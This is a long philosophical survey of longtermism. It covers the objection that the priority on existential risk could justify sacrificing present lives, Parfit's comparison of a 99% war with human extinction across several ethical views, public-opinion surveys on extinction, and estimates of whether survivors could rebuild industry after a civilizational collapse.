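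Crary writes that even longtermists who oppose violence offer "frighteningly few safeguards" against reasoning like a murderous dictator's. This is too harsh on anyone who really accepts a ban on killing innocent people, since that ban forbids the killing outright. But none of the six premises in the case for putting existential risk first supplies such a ban, so it needs a separate basis. The ban also doesn't help the 100 million people in the middle column, who are left unsaved rather than attacked.

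#### Do later versions of longtermism escape?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on existential risk, concedes in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* that many of the criticisms of Bostrom are correct. But he thinks that later writers, above all Ord, have rebuilt the argument without Bostrom's more unusual assumptions. It no longer depends on total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being. It also doesn't require simulated minds or the settlement of space, since trillions of people could still live on Earth. Belfield thinks the argument doesn't rely on tiny probabilities either. He cites Ord's one-in-six estimate of existential risk and thinks that good policies, such as strong arms control, could reduce the risk by 1 to 10%.

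These changes make the priority on existential risk easier to accept, but larger probabilities make the sacrifice problem worse for a utilitarian. If all of Ord's one in six were a risk of extinction, a policy that cut that risk by a tenth would save more than 130 million expected lives among people alive today. Even a utilitarian who ignored future generations would then have a reason to accept 100 million certain deaths in return for that policy. The limit on permissible means rules out the killing, and the more realistic numbers do not.

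Belfield also replies that critics have long objected that every form of consequentialism (the family of theories that judge acts by their results) would permit mass murder, and that some rival theories also allow terrible acts in extreme cases. Sharing this problem with other theories doesn't solve it, but it does mean that the problem is no special reason to reject concern for the far future. Belfield also finds the charge odd when made against people who give such high priority to peace and disarmament. *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a critical review of MacAskill's book, argues that even his moderate version of longtermism keeps the utilitarian idea that more of a good thing is better, and so still has "deeply problematic" conclusions.

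#### Would the sums ever favour it in practice?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström illustrated the sacrifice objection with a hypothetical case. The head of the CIA tells the American president that an unidentified person somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who took Bostrom's calculations literally might decide to destroy the whole country with nuclear weapons.

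Häggström pointed out that the attack would probably raise the risk of a global nuclear war by more than one in a million, so the president would have miscalculated. The same is likely to be true of almost any plan that involves killing 100 million people. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction to within one part in a million, so a politician who claimed to know that a massacre would lower it by that much would be mistaken or lying. But Häggström doubted that leaders would understand such points, and he finally endorsed an absolute rule that some acts are forbidden, however much future value is at stake. He otherwise tends to support longtermism, and according to Balwit he resents how Torres has used the example.

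Torres has a reasonable answer to purely practical replies. A theory is flawed if it implies that an atrocity would be right in principle, even if the circumstances that would lead anyone to commit it never arise.

People could also misuse the idea. The philosopher Peter Singer (2021), in *The Hinge of History*, credits Torres with showing that an existential-risk perspective can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" while excusing almost anything that improves humanity's chances of surviving to spread beyond Earth. In the full text, republished by Common Dreams (2021), he recalls that Marx's vision of communism as the goal of history gave Lenin and Stalin a justification for their crimes, and that the Nazis used the promise of a "Thousand-Year Reich" in a similar way. Singer says he does not suspect present believers of approving of atrocities, but adds that Marx never imagined a government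 terrorizing people in his name either.

Balwit says it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to such abuse than other ideologies, but argues that longtermists are unusually careful people. Many give regularly to charity or avoid meat, and they spend their working lives trying to prevent nuclear war and engineered plagues. But the character of a movement's early members is weak evidence about who will invoke its ideas later. The case of Sam Bankman-Fried, one of the movement's biggest funders, also weakens the argument. His cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Crary treats the scandal as secondary, because in her view the ideas would do harm even if everyone who acted on them obeyed the law.

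A sacrifice of freedom is easier to imagine than a sacrifice of 100 million lives. Bostrom has explored whether very intrusive mass surveillance might be necessary if technology ever let individuals destroy civilization. Belfield objects that the main threats come from states and large companies, so the benefit of watching everybody would be too small to justify it. That is a sensible objection to surveillance today, but it would be weaker in the hypothetical case he mentions, where anyone with a microwave oven could make a nuclear weapon.

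### Diversion

Longtermists are unlikely ever to face a choice about killing 100 million people, but they decide every year which causes to fund. Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, illustrates the reasoning with a thought experiment in *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*. He asks the reader to imagine all the people who could ever live, more than 99.999% of whom are not yet born, discussing what one of the few early ones should do. That person could prevent up to 10,000 untimely deaths, or could reduce the risk of extinction by one in 100 million and so help about 100 million of the people in the discussion. Much of the thought experiment's persuasiveness comes from including people who may never exist.

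Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating actions we can often ignore, at least at first, all the effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and treat them as "little more than tie-breakers". A hundred years covers the remaining life of nearly everyone now alive. Balwit answers that in their paper they first work through the implications of total utilitarianism, then consider what follows if that assumption is relaxed. Bostrom wrote that unrestricted altruism is too scarce to "fritter" away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". According to the essay in Current Affairs, Singer called this a harsh way to describe donations to the global poor.

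Torres and Crary both cite a passage from the 2013 doctoral thesis of Nick Beckstead, who later oversaw large grants to Bostrom's institute. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. Torres says this supports white supremacy. Balwit replies that Beckstead was discussing indirect effects, not people's worth, and that other things are not equal, since donations go much further in poor countries. As a student on about $20,000 a year, Beckstead had given thousands to fight global poverty. According to Crary, he later added a note to the thesis denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that public health work should generally prioritize worse-off countries.

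Beckstead's giving defends him well personally. But the passage still shows how an argument about the far future can affect ordinary decisions about whom to save, and that practical facts about the cost of saving lives are what keep the argument from favouring the rich.

Balwit answers the diversion charge mainly by arguing that longtermists ask where a little extra money would do the most good, not how the world should divide all its resources. At the time, longtermist causes received roughly $200 million a year, while the world spent about $60 billion on ice cream. Philanthropists gave $5 billion to $9 billion a year to work on climate change, and governments and companies spent hundreds of billions more. A person could consistently want the world to spend much more on climate change and still give their own money to preventing engineered pandemics, which had far fewer funders.

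These figures show that longtermists had not redirected a large share of the world's resources. But at GiveWell's estimate of $5,000 per life, $200 million could still save about 40,000 people a year. The net loss of life from spending it on longtermist work is probably smaller, since some of the donors would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful, and some of the work may save lives soon anyway. Balwit mentions longtermists who worked on COVID, and projects to secure food supplies during catastrophes.

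The reply about extra money works only for a small group of donors, because it relies on governments and other charities to pay for hospitals, famine relief and clean energy. If they adopted the same ranking, nobody would be left to do that work. A longtermist can answer that extra spending on existential risk would become less useful as the total grew, so the balance would shift back towards other causes. That is plausible on ordinary estimates of the benefits, but much less clear if each further 10^-8 reduction in the risk is worth 100 million lives.

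Singer proposes that people trying to prevent extinction should focus on methods that also benefit people now and in the near future. In the essay republished by Common Dreams, he writes that if this is a decisive moment in history, helping people out of poverty and into education is as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else, and if it isn't, the help will still have been worthwhile. He gives no evidence that such help is as likely to improve the outcome, and primary schools seem unlikely to reduce the danger of an engineered plague as much as the same money spent on detecting new pathogens. Crary rejects his proposal for a different reason. She thinks effective altruism, even without the focus on extinction, measures the results of separate interventions and so overlooks the unjust institutions that keep people poor and exposed to disaster. On her view, moving the $200 million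 to bed nets would save lives but leave those institutions unchanged.

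## Whether losing future people makes extinction uniquely bad

Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second would kill 80 million more. If only deaths count, the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as large as the difference between the two wars. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that the second difference is larger must think that extinction involves a further loss, beyond those 80 million deaths, that is worse than 7.84 billion deaths.

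Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, pictures the disagreement as a graph of badness against the number of deaths. Everyone's line rises until the last person dies. It then flattens for some people, jumps for others, and drops for the few who believe a world without human beings would be better. The table gives scores for Parfit's second gap on four views, assuming that the survivors of the 99% war fully recover.

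| View | Second gap | When it exceeds the first gap |
|---|---|---|
| Total view: the best outcome has the greatest sum of well-being | 80 million deaths, plus all the good lives that would have followed | If more than 7.84 billion future lives are lost |
| Person-affecting view: an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway | 80 million deaths | Never |
| Equivalence view: extinction is bad only through the deaths and suffering it involves | 80 million deaths, plus any extra suffering from knowing that humanity is ending | Only if that suffering is almost as bad as death for everybody |
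| Humanity's continuation matters for its own sake | 80 million deaths, plus the value of that continuation | If continuation matters more than 7.84 billion deaths |

### The total view

If a life that never begins is as great a loss as a death, the ranking reverses at 7.84 billion future lives, which is less than the number of people alive today. Even Thorstad's pessimistic model, with about 40 billion future lives, exceeds that threshold.

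The second gap can also be larger if future lives count for less than present ones. If 40 billion lie ahead, it is larger as long as each counts for more than a fifth of a present death. With Setiya's 8 trillion, the break-even weight is about a thousandth, and with Bostrom's 10^16 it is less than a millionth. So for people who expect a very long future, whether the second gap is larger depends almost entirely on whether possible people count at all, rather than on how much they count.

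The result also depends on the survivors. Suppose they have a probability p of recovering fully and otherwise lose the whole future, which contains F lives. The 99% war then costs (1 − p)F future lives on average, and killing the survivors too costs the remaining pF. The second gap is larger only if

(2p − 1)F > 7.84 billion

The minimum p is just over 50% when F is enormous and about 60% when F is 40 billion. A totalist who thinks survivors would probably never recover should therefore disagree with Parfit about which gap is larger.

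F could also be negative. Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Parfit himself wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. Some philosophers think that the suffering people inflict on animals could outweigh the good in human lives. If they are right and the suffering continues, then on the total view, the loss of the future counts in favour of extinction.

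Most critics are troubled by how much the total view can demand. If 10^16 good lives lie ahead and survivors are certain to recover, the calculation behind the sacrifice objection implies that even the war that kills 99% of people is better than a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. A 2021 review of Ord's *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books argues that the demands also grow as people meet them, because each success makes the future more valuable and so justifies a greater sacrifice to protect it. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity can expect six centuries. Halving the risk permanently raises that to twelve, and removing all the risks that people create raises it to 10,000.

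This spiral arises only if one generation can lower the risk for all later ones. In Thorstad's constant-risk model, a generation that could eliminate only its own century's risk would add just one century to humanity's expected future, so the demands on it would be large but limited. The one-in-a-million trade is harder to avoid because it follows directly from adding up lives.

### Person-affecting views

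The usual slogan for these views is that we should make people happy, not make happy people. Torres describes the philosopher Jan Narveson's version, on which there would be nothing bad about everyone freely choosing to have no children, even if humanity died out as a result. The calculation leaves out people who would have existed only if humanity had survived, so the first gap stays 99 times as large as the second however long the future might have been.

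Parfit raised the best-known difficulty, the non-identity problem. Who is born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and a world war would change the timing for everybody. Suppose the 99% war poisons the soil, so that for a thousand years the survivors' descendants have short and painful lives that are still just worth living. Without the war, other people would have been born instead. The war is therefore not worse for any of those descendants, and on a strict person-affecting view there is nothing to regret in their condition.

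A view that excludes future people from the second gap also excludes nearly all of them from the first. This is awkward for critics of extinction-focused priorities who worry about the damage a disaster would leave for later generations.

The claim that adding happy people is neutral also creates a problem by itself. Mogensen explains this problem, which comes from the philosopher John Broome, using small examples in which numbers represent how well each person's life goes.

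| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | Never exists |
| B | 6 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 5 |

If adding Beom-seok is neutral, C is not better than A. But C is better than B, because the same two people exist in both, and in C their total well-being is higher and equally shared. So B can't be better than A, or C would be better than A too. Yet B differs from A only in that Afryea gains and a neutral life is added. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can stop a real gain from making an outcome better, and it can likewise stop a loss from making an outcome worse.

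Many people who think that adding happy lives is neutral also think that adding miserable lives is bad. Nils Holtug argued that this pair of beliefs favours extinction, since any large generation will include some miserable people and the happiness of the rest would count for nothing. Mogensen replies that if neutrality is "greedy", meaning that neutral additions can cancel losses, the happy lives may cancel the badness of the miserable ones. But they may equally cancel whatever else is good about human survival. Someone who holds both beliefs need not favour extinction, but will have trouble explaining why survival would be better.

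### Extinction as the largest possible death toll

Torres distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, much as one might distinguish dying from being dead, and holds that only going extinct can be bad, a position called the equivalence view. On this view, a disaster that caused extinction would be the worst possible, because no other could kill as many people, but the fact that no one survived would not make it any worse. Torres still favours strong measures to prevent such a disaster.

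Person-affecting views lead to this conclusion, and so do some theories about right and wrong that don't rank outcomes at all. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, approaches the question as a contractualist. On this theory, roughly, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

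- it would prevent millions of people from being born
- it would end rational life and civilization
- it would cause existing people pain or death
- it would cause various psychological traumas

She argues that only the last two reasons are admissible. *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (Beard and Kaczmarek, 2020) traces her rejection of the first reason to the premise that nobody can have an interest in being brought into existence.

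A contractualist might not accept the score of 99 to 1, because it comes from adding up deaths. Marina Moreno argues that longtermist conclusions don't follow if we refuse to add up claims across people, according to an editorial in the Intergenerational Justice Review's *Existential and unknown risks for future generations* (2022). If we refuse to do that, it is also hard to say that 7.92 billion deaths are 99 times as bad as 80 million, since no single victim loses more in one case than in the other.

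Torres suggests that people who knew that everything was ending would feel a despair that other disasters don't cause, since "it's not the end of the world" would no longer comfort anyone. But to make the second gap larger than the first, this despair would have to outweigh 7.84 billion deaths, so it would have to be about 98% as bad as death for each of the eight billion people. That is hard to believe of a war that kills most people before they know how it will end.

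The equivalence view is least convincing when nobody is harmed. Torres imagines an AI that persuades everyone, with good arguments, to have no children, so that humanity dies out over 120 years. An equivalence theorist would presumably have no objection, but the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Part of the unease about such a case may come from picturing the last people old, alone and without care, and their suffering is bad on the equivalence view too. But many people would still feel that something had been lost even if machines cared for the last generation perfectly, and the equivalence view implies that this feeling is mistaken.

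### Valuing humanity without counting lives

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) offers an explanation of that feeling that doesn't depend on more people always being better. He holds that humanity has "final value", meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, and that the right response to something with final value is to sustain it. Someone who cherishes the Great Sphinx, for example, wants it to last but doesn't have to build more of them.

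This explains why people seem to care whether trillions of people all live at once and then die out or live one generation after another for millions of years. The total view can't explain this, because if extinction were bad only because it prevents happy lives, the timing would make no difference. *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, an undated study by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, found that participants preferred a longer history with fewer people alive at once, such as a million people at a time for 300,000 years, to a shorter and more crowded one.

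Frick's view adds a single value to the second gap, and that value doesn't grow with the number of people who might live in space. He doesn't say how many human lives humanity's survival is worth. Somebody could agree with him that extinction involves a special loss and still think that loss matters less than 7.84 billion deaths, so his argument alone doesn't establish Parfit's ranking.

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns questions what Frick wants to preserve. Humanity is less like the Sphinx than like a forest, which survives only if new trees replace the old ones. If the value belongs to individual people, we could respect it fully while creating no more of them and letting humanity die out. If it belongs to something larger, Frick needs to say what that is. She imagines a catastrophe that leaves one man and one woman who can barely feed themselves and can never rebuild the population. The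 species survives, but humanity seems to be over. Frick himself says that our reason is to keep humanity flourishing, not to ensure that it "grimly soldiers on". On that reading, permanent destitution would destroy much of the same value as extinction.

*Why prevent human extinction?* (2024) objects more broadly that the extra value all "additional value" views give to humanity's existence will inevitably conflict with other things that matter. For example, such a view might favour ten thousand people scraping by for a million years over ten billion living well for a thousand. Frick can avoid that conclusion by insisting on flourishing, but then his case for survival depends more on the welfare of future people. He also wants to hold that adding happy people is neutral, and on Mogensen's analysis those neutral additions could cancel out the value of humanity's survival.

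The philosopher Samuel Scheffler starts from the lives of people who already exist. Suppose everyone became infertile, so that the people now alive would be the last. Nobody would die early, but Scheffler thinks the news would be profoundly depressing, because searching for a cancer cure or campaigning for fairer institutions makes sense only if others will carry on the work. Susan Wolf replied that people could still find value in what they were doing.

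If the war is sudden, nobody would be left to find their work pointless, so this reason adds little to Parfit's second gap even if Scheffler is right. Scheffler's other argument applies better to that case. He thinks valuing something involves wanting it to last, and extinction would end friendship, singing, jokes and nearly everything else that people value.

Neither argument gives the far future much weight. The review in The New York Review of Books argues for limiting our sacrifices by citing the mistake of the boy in *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. The living need enough of a future for their projects to have a point, and later generations can protect the rest. That makes the theory less demanding, but it gives people today little reason to care whether humanity lasts ten thousand years or a billion.

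### Survey experiments

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports the British survey in which under a quarter of people sided with Parfit, and repeats of it with other groups. Participants ranked the three outcomes, and only those who ranked "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst then compared the two gaps. The researchers counted anyone who thought the second gap was greater as judging extinction "uniquely bad".

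The British and American participants each saw one of five versions, assigned at random. The basic version described only the three outcomes. One version replaced people with zebras, another replaced death with sterility, and a third asked participants to remember the long-term consequences. In the last version, humanity recovered from the 80% catastrophe and went on to a very long future, better than today in every conceivable way. Oxford students and people who called existential risk their most important cause saw only the basic and last versions.

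| Version | British public (1,251) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Existential-risk supporters (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The numbers in brackets are the sizes of the whole samples, but the percentages leave out people who didn't rank the outcomes as expected. This matters most for the students, since only 65 of the 99 who saw the basic version gave the expected ranking. Of all 99, 24% judged extinction uniquely bad.

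The researchers chose 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. With eight billion people, this makes the first gap 6.4 billion deaths and the second 1.6 billion, a ratio of four to one instead of 99 to one. People who focus on deaths might have been even less likely to choose the second gap in Parfit's version.

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people concentrate on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The reminder supports this, since it more than doubled the share who chose the second gap in both countries. But it also told participants that survivors could recover, and no version asked them to dwell on what mass death would be like for the victims. The result shows that thinking about the future affects people's answers, but not that the answers given after the reminder are more considered. The sterility result is weaker because the difference from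 the basic version was not statistically significant among Americans.

The utopian version comes closest to testing the total view, because it guarantees both recovery and an excellent future. Most participants agreed with Parfit in this version, but 23% of the British and 33% of the Americans didn't. Some of them may hold something like a person-affecting view. When a separate sample of 183 Americans rated whether an extra happy person makes the world better, their average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale, close to the midpoint.

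More recently, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024 about how much priority preventing extinction should have. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, but ahead of transport and car crashes. The median American put the chance of extinction within a century at 5% and thought it would have to be 30% to become society's top priority. In China the figures were 15% and 40%.

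These preferences were hard to shift. In one experiment, participants first considered a threat to a city of a million people. This lowered the median risk at which they would make preventing extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not change how they ranked it against other issues. A short course in expected value didn't change their priorities either. But 63% of an earlier American sample agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's "very highest priority" when the question mentioned no alternatives. Coleman and colleagues did not ask people to choose between preventing extinction and preventing a catastrophe with survivors, so their results provide little evidence about Parfit's two gaps.

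Surveys can show that Parfit's ranking is not common sense and that much of the disagreement comes from what people imagine happening after a catastrophe. They can also help a government judge what its citizens would support. But majority opinion can't settle whether someone who never exists has lost anything, and surveys can't include the future people who have the most at stake on the total view.

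## Whether survivors would rebuild after a collapse

Parfit's ranking depends on what the surviving 1% would do. In the survey version where most people agreed with him, the researchers told participants that humanity recovered and had a very long and good future. Recovery from a real catastrophe would not be guaranteed, because enough survivors would have to live through the first few decades and their descendants would have to regain industry and science.

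MichaelA (2020), in *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, points out that some kinds of recovery may be unlikely after some disasters even if other kinds are likely, and that opinions about the odds already influence whether large sums of money go to work on collapse. Recovery here means the return of industry and science, not of population or values.

### Would anyone survive?

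Luisa Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, asked whether humanity would die out within about a generation after each of three catastrophes. She assumed that each one led to collapse, meaning that nearly all the world's critical systems failed at once for more than six months.

| Killed by the catastrophe | Survivors | Other damage | Extinction within a generation |
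|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, nuclear winter | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same or worse, plus biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez doubts that the first catastrophe would cause a worldwide collapse. If it did, the food and goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for only a few months to a year. She expects violent competition for these supplies, which would leave perhaps 10 to 100 million people alive. A plague that killed half of humanity could therefore lead to a collapse that raised the total death toll to about 99%.

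Survivors could live on leftover supplies for between a year and a decade while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. Many would already know how, since one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Repopulating the Earth might take only 100 to 1,000 people, if there were enough of each sex.

In one discouraging precedent, more than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition slowly died in the Arctic because they didn't know how to hunt there, while the local Inuit thrived. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook for the knowledge that would have saved expeditions like this one and found nearly all of it. But reading about a skill is a poor substitute for growing up with it, so the subsistence farmers are probably a better reason for optimism than the handbook.

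In the second case, a nuclear winter might cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10 to 30°C and the Southern Hemisphere by 5 to 10°C. Rodriguez expects hundreds of millions more people to die of hunger and violence. But farming would probably remain possible in places such as New Zealand and parts of Australia, and the cold would last ten years at most. Fallout would kill many people but would not reach everyone.

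The third case leaves so few people that they might have trouble finding each other. If they lived in bands of ten, spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet another. Rodriguez thinks they would find each other within a generation unless fear of disease kept them apart. She expects droughts, storms and epidemics to reduce their numbers to tens of thousands. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not at a death toll somewhere between 99.999% and 99.9999% of the population, which would leave 80,000 to 8,000 people.

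These estimates are informed guesses. Rodriguez interviewed experts, but she reports spending only about an hour each on natural disasters and on whether scattered groups would find each other. She calls the work a first step.

### What if every group faces the same danger?

Rodriguez also worked out how pessimistic somebody would have to be to expect extinction. Suppose eight million people survive in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that every group dies out is

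0.99^800 ≈ 0.0003

or about 1 in 3,000. If the same people live in 80 groups of 100,000, the chance is 0.99^80, or 45%. With eight groups of a million it is 92%, though Rodriguez finds it implausible that a group so large would have a 99% chance of disappearing.

The calculation depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a shared disaster, such as a second pandemic, that kills all 800 groups. Even if each group's overall chance of dying out is still 99%, the chance of extinction rises to just over 5%, more than 150 times as high as before.

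Uncertainty about living conditions has an even larger effect. Suppose the world after the collapse is equally likely to be harsh, with each group having a 99.99% chance of dying out, or milder, with each having a 98.01% chance. The average is still 99%. In the harsh world, there is a 92% chance that all 800 groups die out, while in the milder one at least one group almost certainly survives. The overall chance of extinction is about 46%.

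Rodriguez acknowledges that her calculation understates the danger if the groups' fates are linked, possibly by nuclear winter, large regional disasters or shared trauma. She still thinks independence is a reasonable approximation, because the survivors would be far apart and would rarely travel. That is a good reply for local droughts and contaminated wells. But the danger from a threat that reaches everyone depends on how likely it is to be deadly nearly everywhere, which we can't estimate by counting groups.

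ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly concludes that a nuclear war seems unlikely to cause extinction directly but would severely weaken humanity's ability to deal with other threats. Rodriguez's estimates don't cover this danger because she deliberately left out the possibility of a second catastrophe.

### Regaining industry and science

In 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez wrote a second study, on whether collapse would cause technological stagnation. She published it in 2022 with "outdated research" in the title and warned that parts of it were likely to be substantially wrong. She now thinks stagnation is somewhat more likely than she did when she wrote it.

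The study starts from a pessimistic case in which survivors' descendants have lost both farming and industry. Farming arose independently in several regions after the last ice age, so Rodriguez expects it to return quickly if the climate is suitable. Industry is harder to predict, because the Industrial Revolution happened only once. Her best guess is that going from farming to industry would take 10,000 years if history were run again, with a range of 500 to 30,000 years. A more pessimistic estimate, based on the assumption that Britain was lucky to industrialize when it did, gives an average of 90,000 years.

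She then estimates how much faster or slower development would be for people living among the remains of an earlier civilization. A multiplier of 2 means twice as fast.

| Influence | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| Fewer natural resources, but more leftover goods | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Books and other surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 |
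| Hostility to technology after the disaster | 0.9 to 1 |
| All of these multiplied together | About 3 to 90 |

With these multipliers, industry returns in 100 to 3,700 years on her best guess and in 1,000 to 33,000 years on her pessimistic one. She converts these times into odds of recovery by estimating the chance that a natural disaster would wipe people out first. If the natural risk of extinction is one in 870,000 per year, based on how long the genus *Homo* has survived, the chance of recovery is between 97% and 99.99%.

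Most of the acceleration comes from the multiplier for institutions and values, which Rodriguez calls very speculative. Without it, the combined multiplier ranges from about 0.5 to 9, so rebuilding could take twice as long as industrializing did the first time.

The odds of recovery also depend on the natural extinction rate. If she uses one in 14,000 per year, an upper limit based only on the record of *Homo sapiens*, the odds on the pessimistic timescale fall to between 32% and 93%. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports risk researcher Seth Baum's warning that the lower rate ignores how natural threats would interact with the weaknesses of modern civilization. This matters less for survivors who no longer depend on power grids and global trade, but they might have to cope with a damaged climate that earlier humans never faced.

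Climate is the main reason Rodriguez became more pessimistic. Extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures might not return to present levels for hundreds of thousands of years. Crooked Timber's *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022) quotes a more hopeful passage from MacAskill's chapter on collapse, in which he found it hard to see how even severe climate change could lead directly to collapse, because richer countries could adapt and frozen land at high latitudes would become available. But survivors who had lost their industry couldn't adapt the way a rich country could, so his argument gives little reason for optimism about recovery.

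MacAskill was optimistic that survivors would rebuild. A disaster that killed 99% of people would leave about 80 million, roughly the world's population in 2500 BC, and they would have tools, buildings and libraries that nobody had then. He also pointed to Hiroshima, which regained its population within about a decade of the atomic bombing. This is a weak precedent for a global collapse, though, because the rest of Japan could send people and supplies. MacAskill put the chance of recovering industry at roughly 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it.

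In a chapter on collapse and recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (Routledge), Belfield considers both extinction after a collapse and permanent failure to recover unlikely, but doesn't think anyone can rule them out. He thinks the more important question is what ethical and political systems the recovered world would have.

### Coal, metal and books

A collapse that lasts for centuries isn't necessarily permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that anyone who calls it permanent must explain why the surviving societies could never reorganize and rebuild. The usual explanation is that modern civilization has already used the resources that were easiest to reach.

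Britain industrialized with coal from shallow deposits, many of which are now gone. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilization from scratch and supervised Rodriguez's research, concluded in a 2015 essay that an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best. MacAskill (2022) recommended the essay on Twitter and called it the only other detailed treatment of recovery he knew of.

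Rodriguez thinks there is still enough coal for at least one more attempt. The North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons in 2018, twice Britain's total output in 1850. It is a surface mine, so people could work it without very advanced technology. Charcoal could replace some of the coal in places with plenty of trees. She is much less sure that there would be enough resources after several collapses. The forum post *Irrecoverable collapse* also suggests charcoal as a possible substitute, but leaves open whether it would work on the necessary scale.

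One large mine is useful only to people who live near it or can transport its coal, and it will eventually run out. The mine is evidence that a lack of coal wouldn't prevent survivors of a collapse today from rebuilding industry, but their prospects could be worse after another century of mining.

Using metals doesn't destroy them, so survivors could melt down cars and steel beams instead of mining ore. Scavenged machine parts would also save them a lot of work. For example, the first precise metal screw threads took two or three centuries to develop, but one surviving screw could help people make many more.

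Knowledge would survive in books. The world has about 2.6 million libraries, and Rodriguez estimates that 80,000 are in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books there could last for centuries. This is an enormous advantage over earlier societies, but people can lose a skill even when they have good examples to study. After the Romans, builders mostly lost the ability to make concrete structures until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing. Small populations are particularly likely to lose skills, because they produce fewer pupils who surpass their teachers.

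The scrap metal and manuals that could help survivors rebuild would deteriorate with time. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) suggests that much of the metal ever refined could corrode into thinly scattered particles within about 500 years. People who began to rebuild after 50 years would find scrapyards and readable manuals, but their descendants 2,000 years later might find neither, and would still have less easily accessible coal than Britain had when it industrialised.

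### Was the Industrial Revolution a fluke?

The philosopher Karim Jebari argued in a 2019 talk that people should be more confident about recovering farming than industry. Farming arose independently in many societies, but industrialization in only one. China and Bengal did not industrialize, even though they seem to have had most of the usual ingredients, including large manufacturing sectors. Jebari concluded that industrialization may have been a "lucky shot".

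MichaelA (2020), in *Civilization Re-Emerging After a Catastrophic Collapse*, offers another explanation for why industrialization began only once. Separate societies took up farming over thousands of years, but by the 18th century trade and empire connected much of the world, so British industrial methods reached other countries within decades. Some of those countries might have industrialized on their own a few centuries later if Britain hadn't done it first.

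Both explanations fit the facts, and one case isn't enough to choose between them. Rodriguez describes a similar disagreement among historians. Some think that Rome, or China under the Song dynasty, came close to industrializing but was unlucky. Others think Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture that encouraged invention. A commenter on MichaelA's post adds that Europe had been taking silver and other wealth from its colonies for three centuries, which survivors couldn't repeat.

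The gap between the agricultural and industrial revolutions is mildly encouraging. Humans lived for hundreds of thousands of years without farming, then industrialized only about 10,000 years after adopting it. But as the commenter who mentioned colonial wealth also points out, this is evidence about how likely a society is to industrialize once it has farming, and a society that has lost both would need to regain farming first.

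David Manheim, replying to the same post, makes the most persuasive argument against applying Jebari's reasoning to a collapse. He argues that earlier societies mainly lacked the knowledge that industrial progress was possible. Unless almost all knowledge disappeared, the survivors' descendants would know that people had once had flying machines and instant communication. Even if the first Industrial Revolution was a fluke, people trying to repeat it would need less luck than those who started it.

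### How long might recovery take?

Historical evidence gives a rough idea of how long each stage takes when it succeeds. In the Near East, about 2,000 years passed between early attempts at farming and established agriculture, according to a review by the archaeologist Melinda Zeder. Wand and Hoyer studied 23 historical series from different regions and found that simple farming societies typically took about 2,500 years to grow into complex pre-industrial ones. Pre-industrial society then took perhaps 500 years to become a modern economy, counting from around 1500, when Europe's agricultural workforce began its slow decline. Together, the three stages take about 5,000 years.

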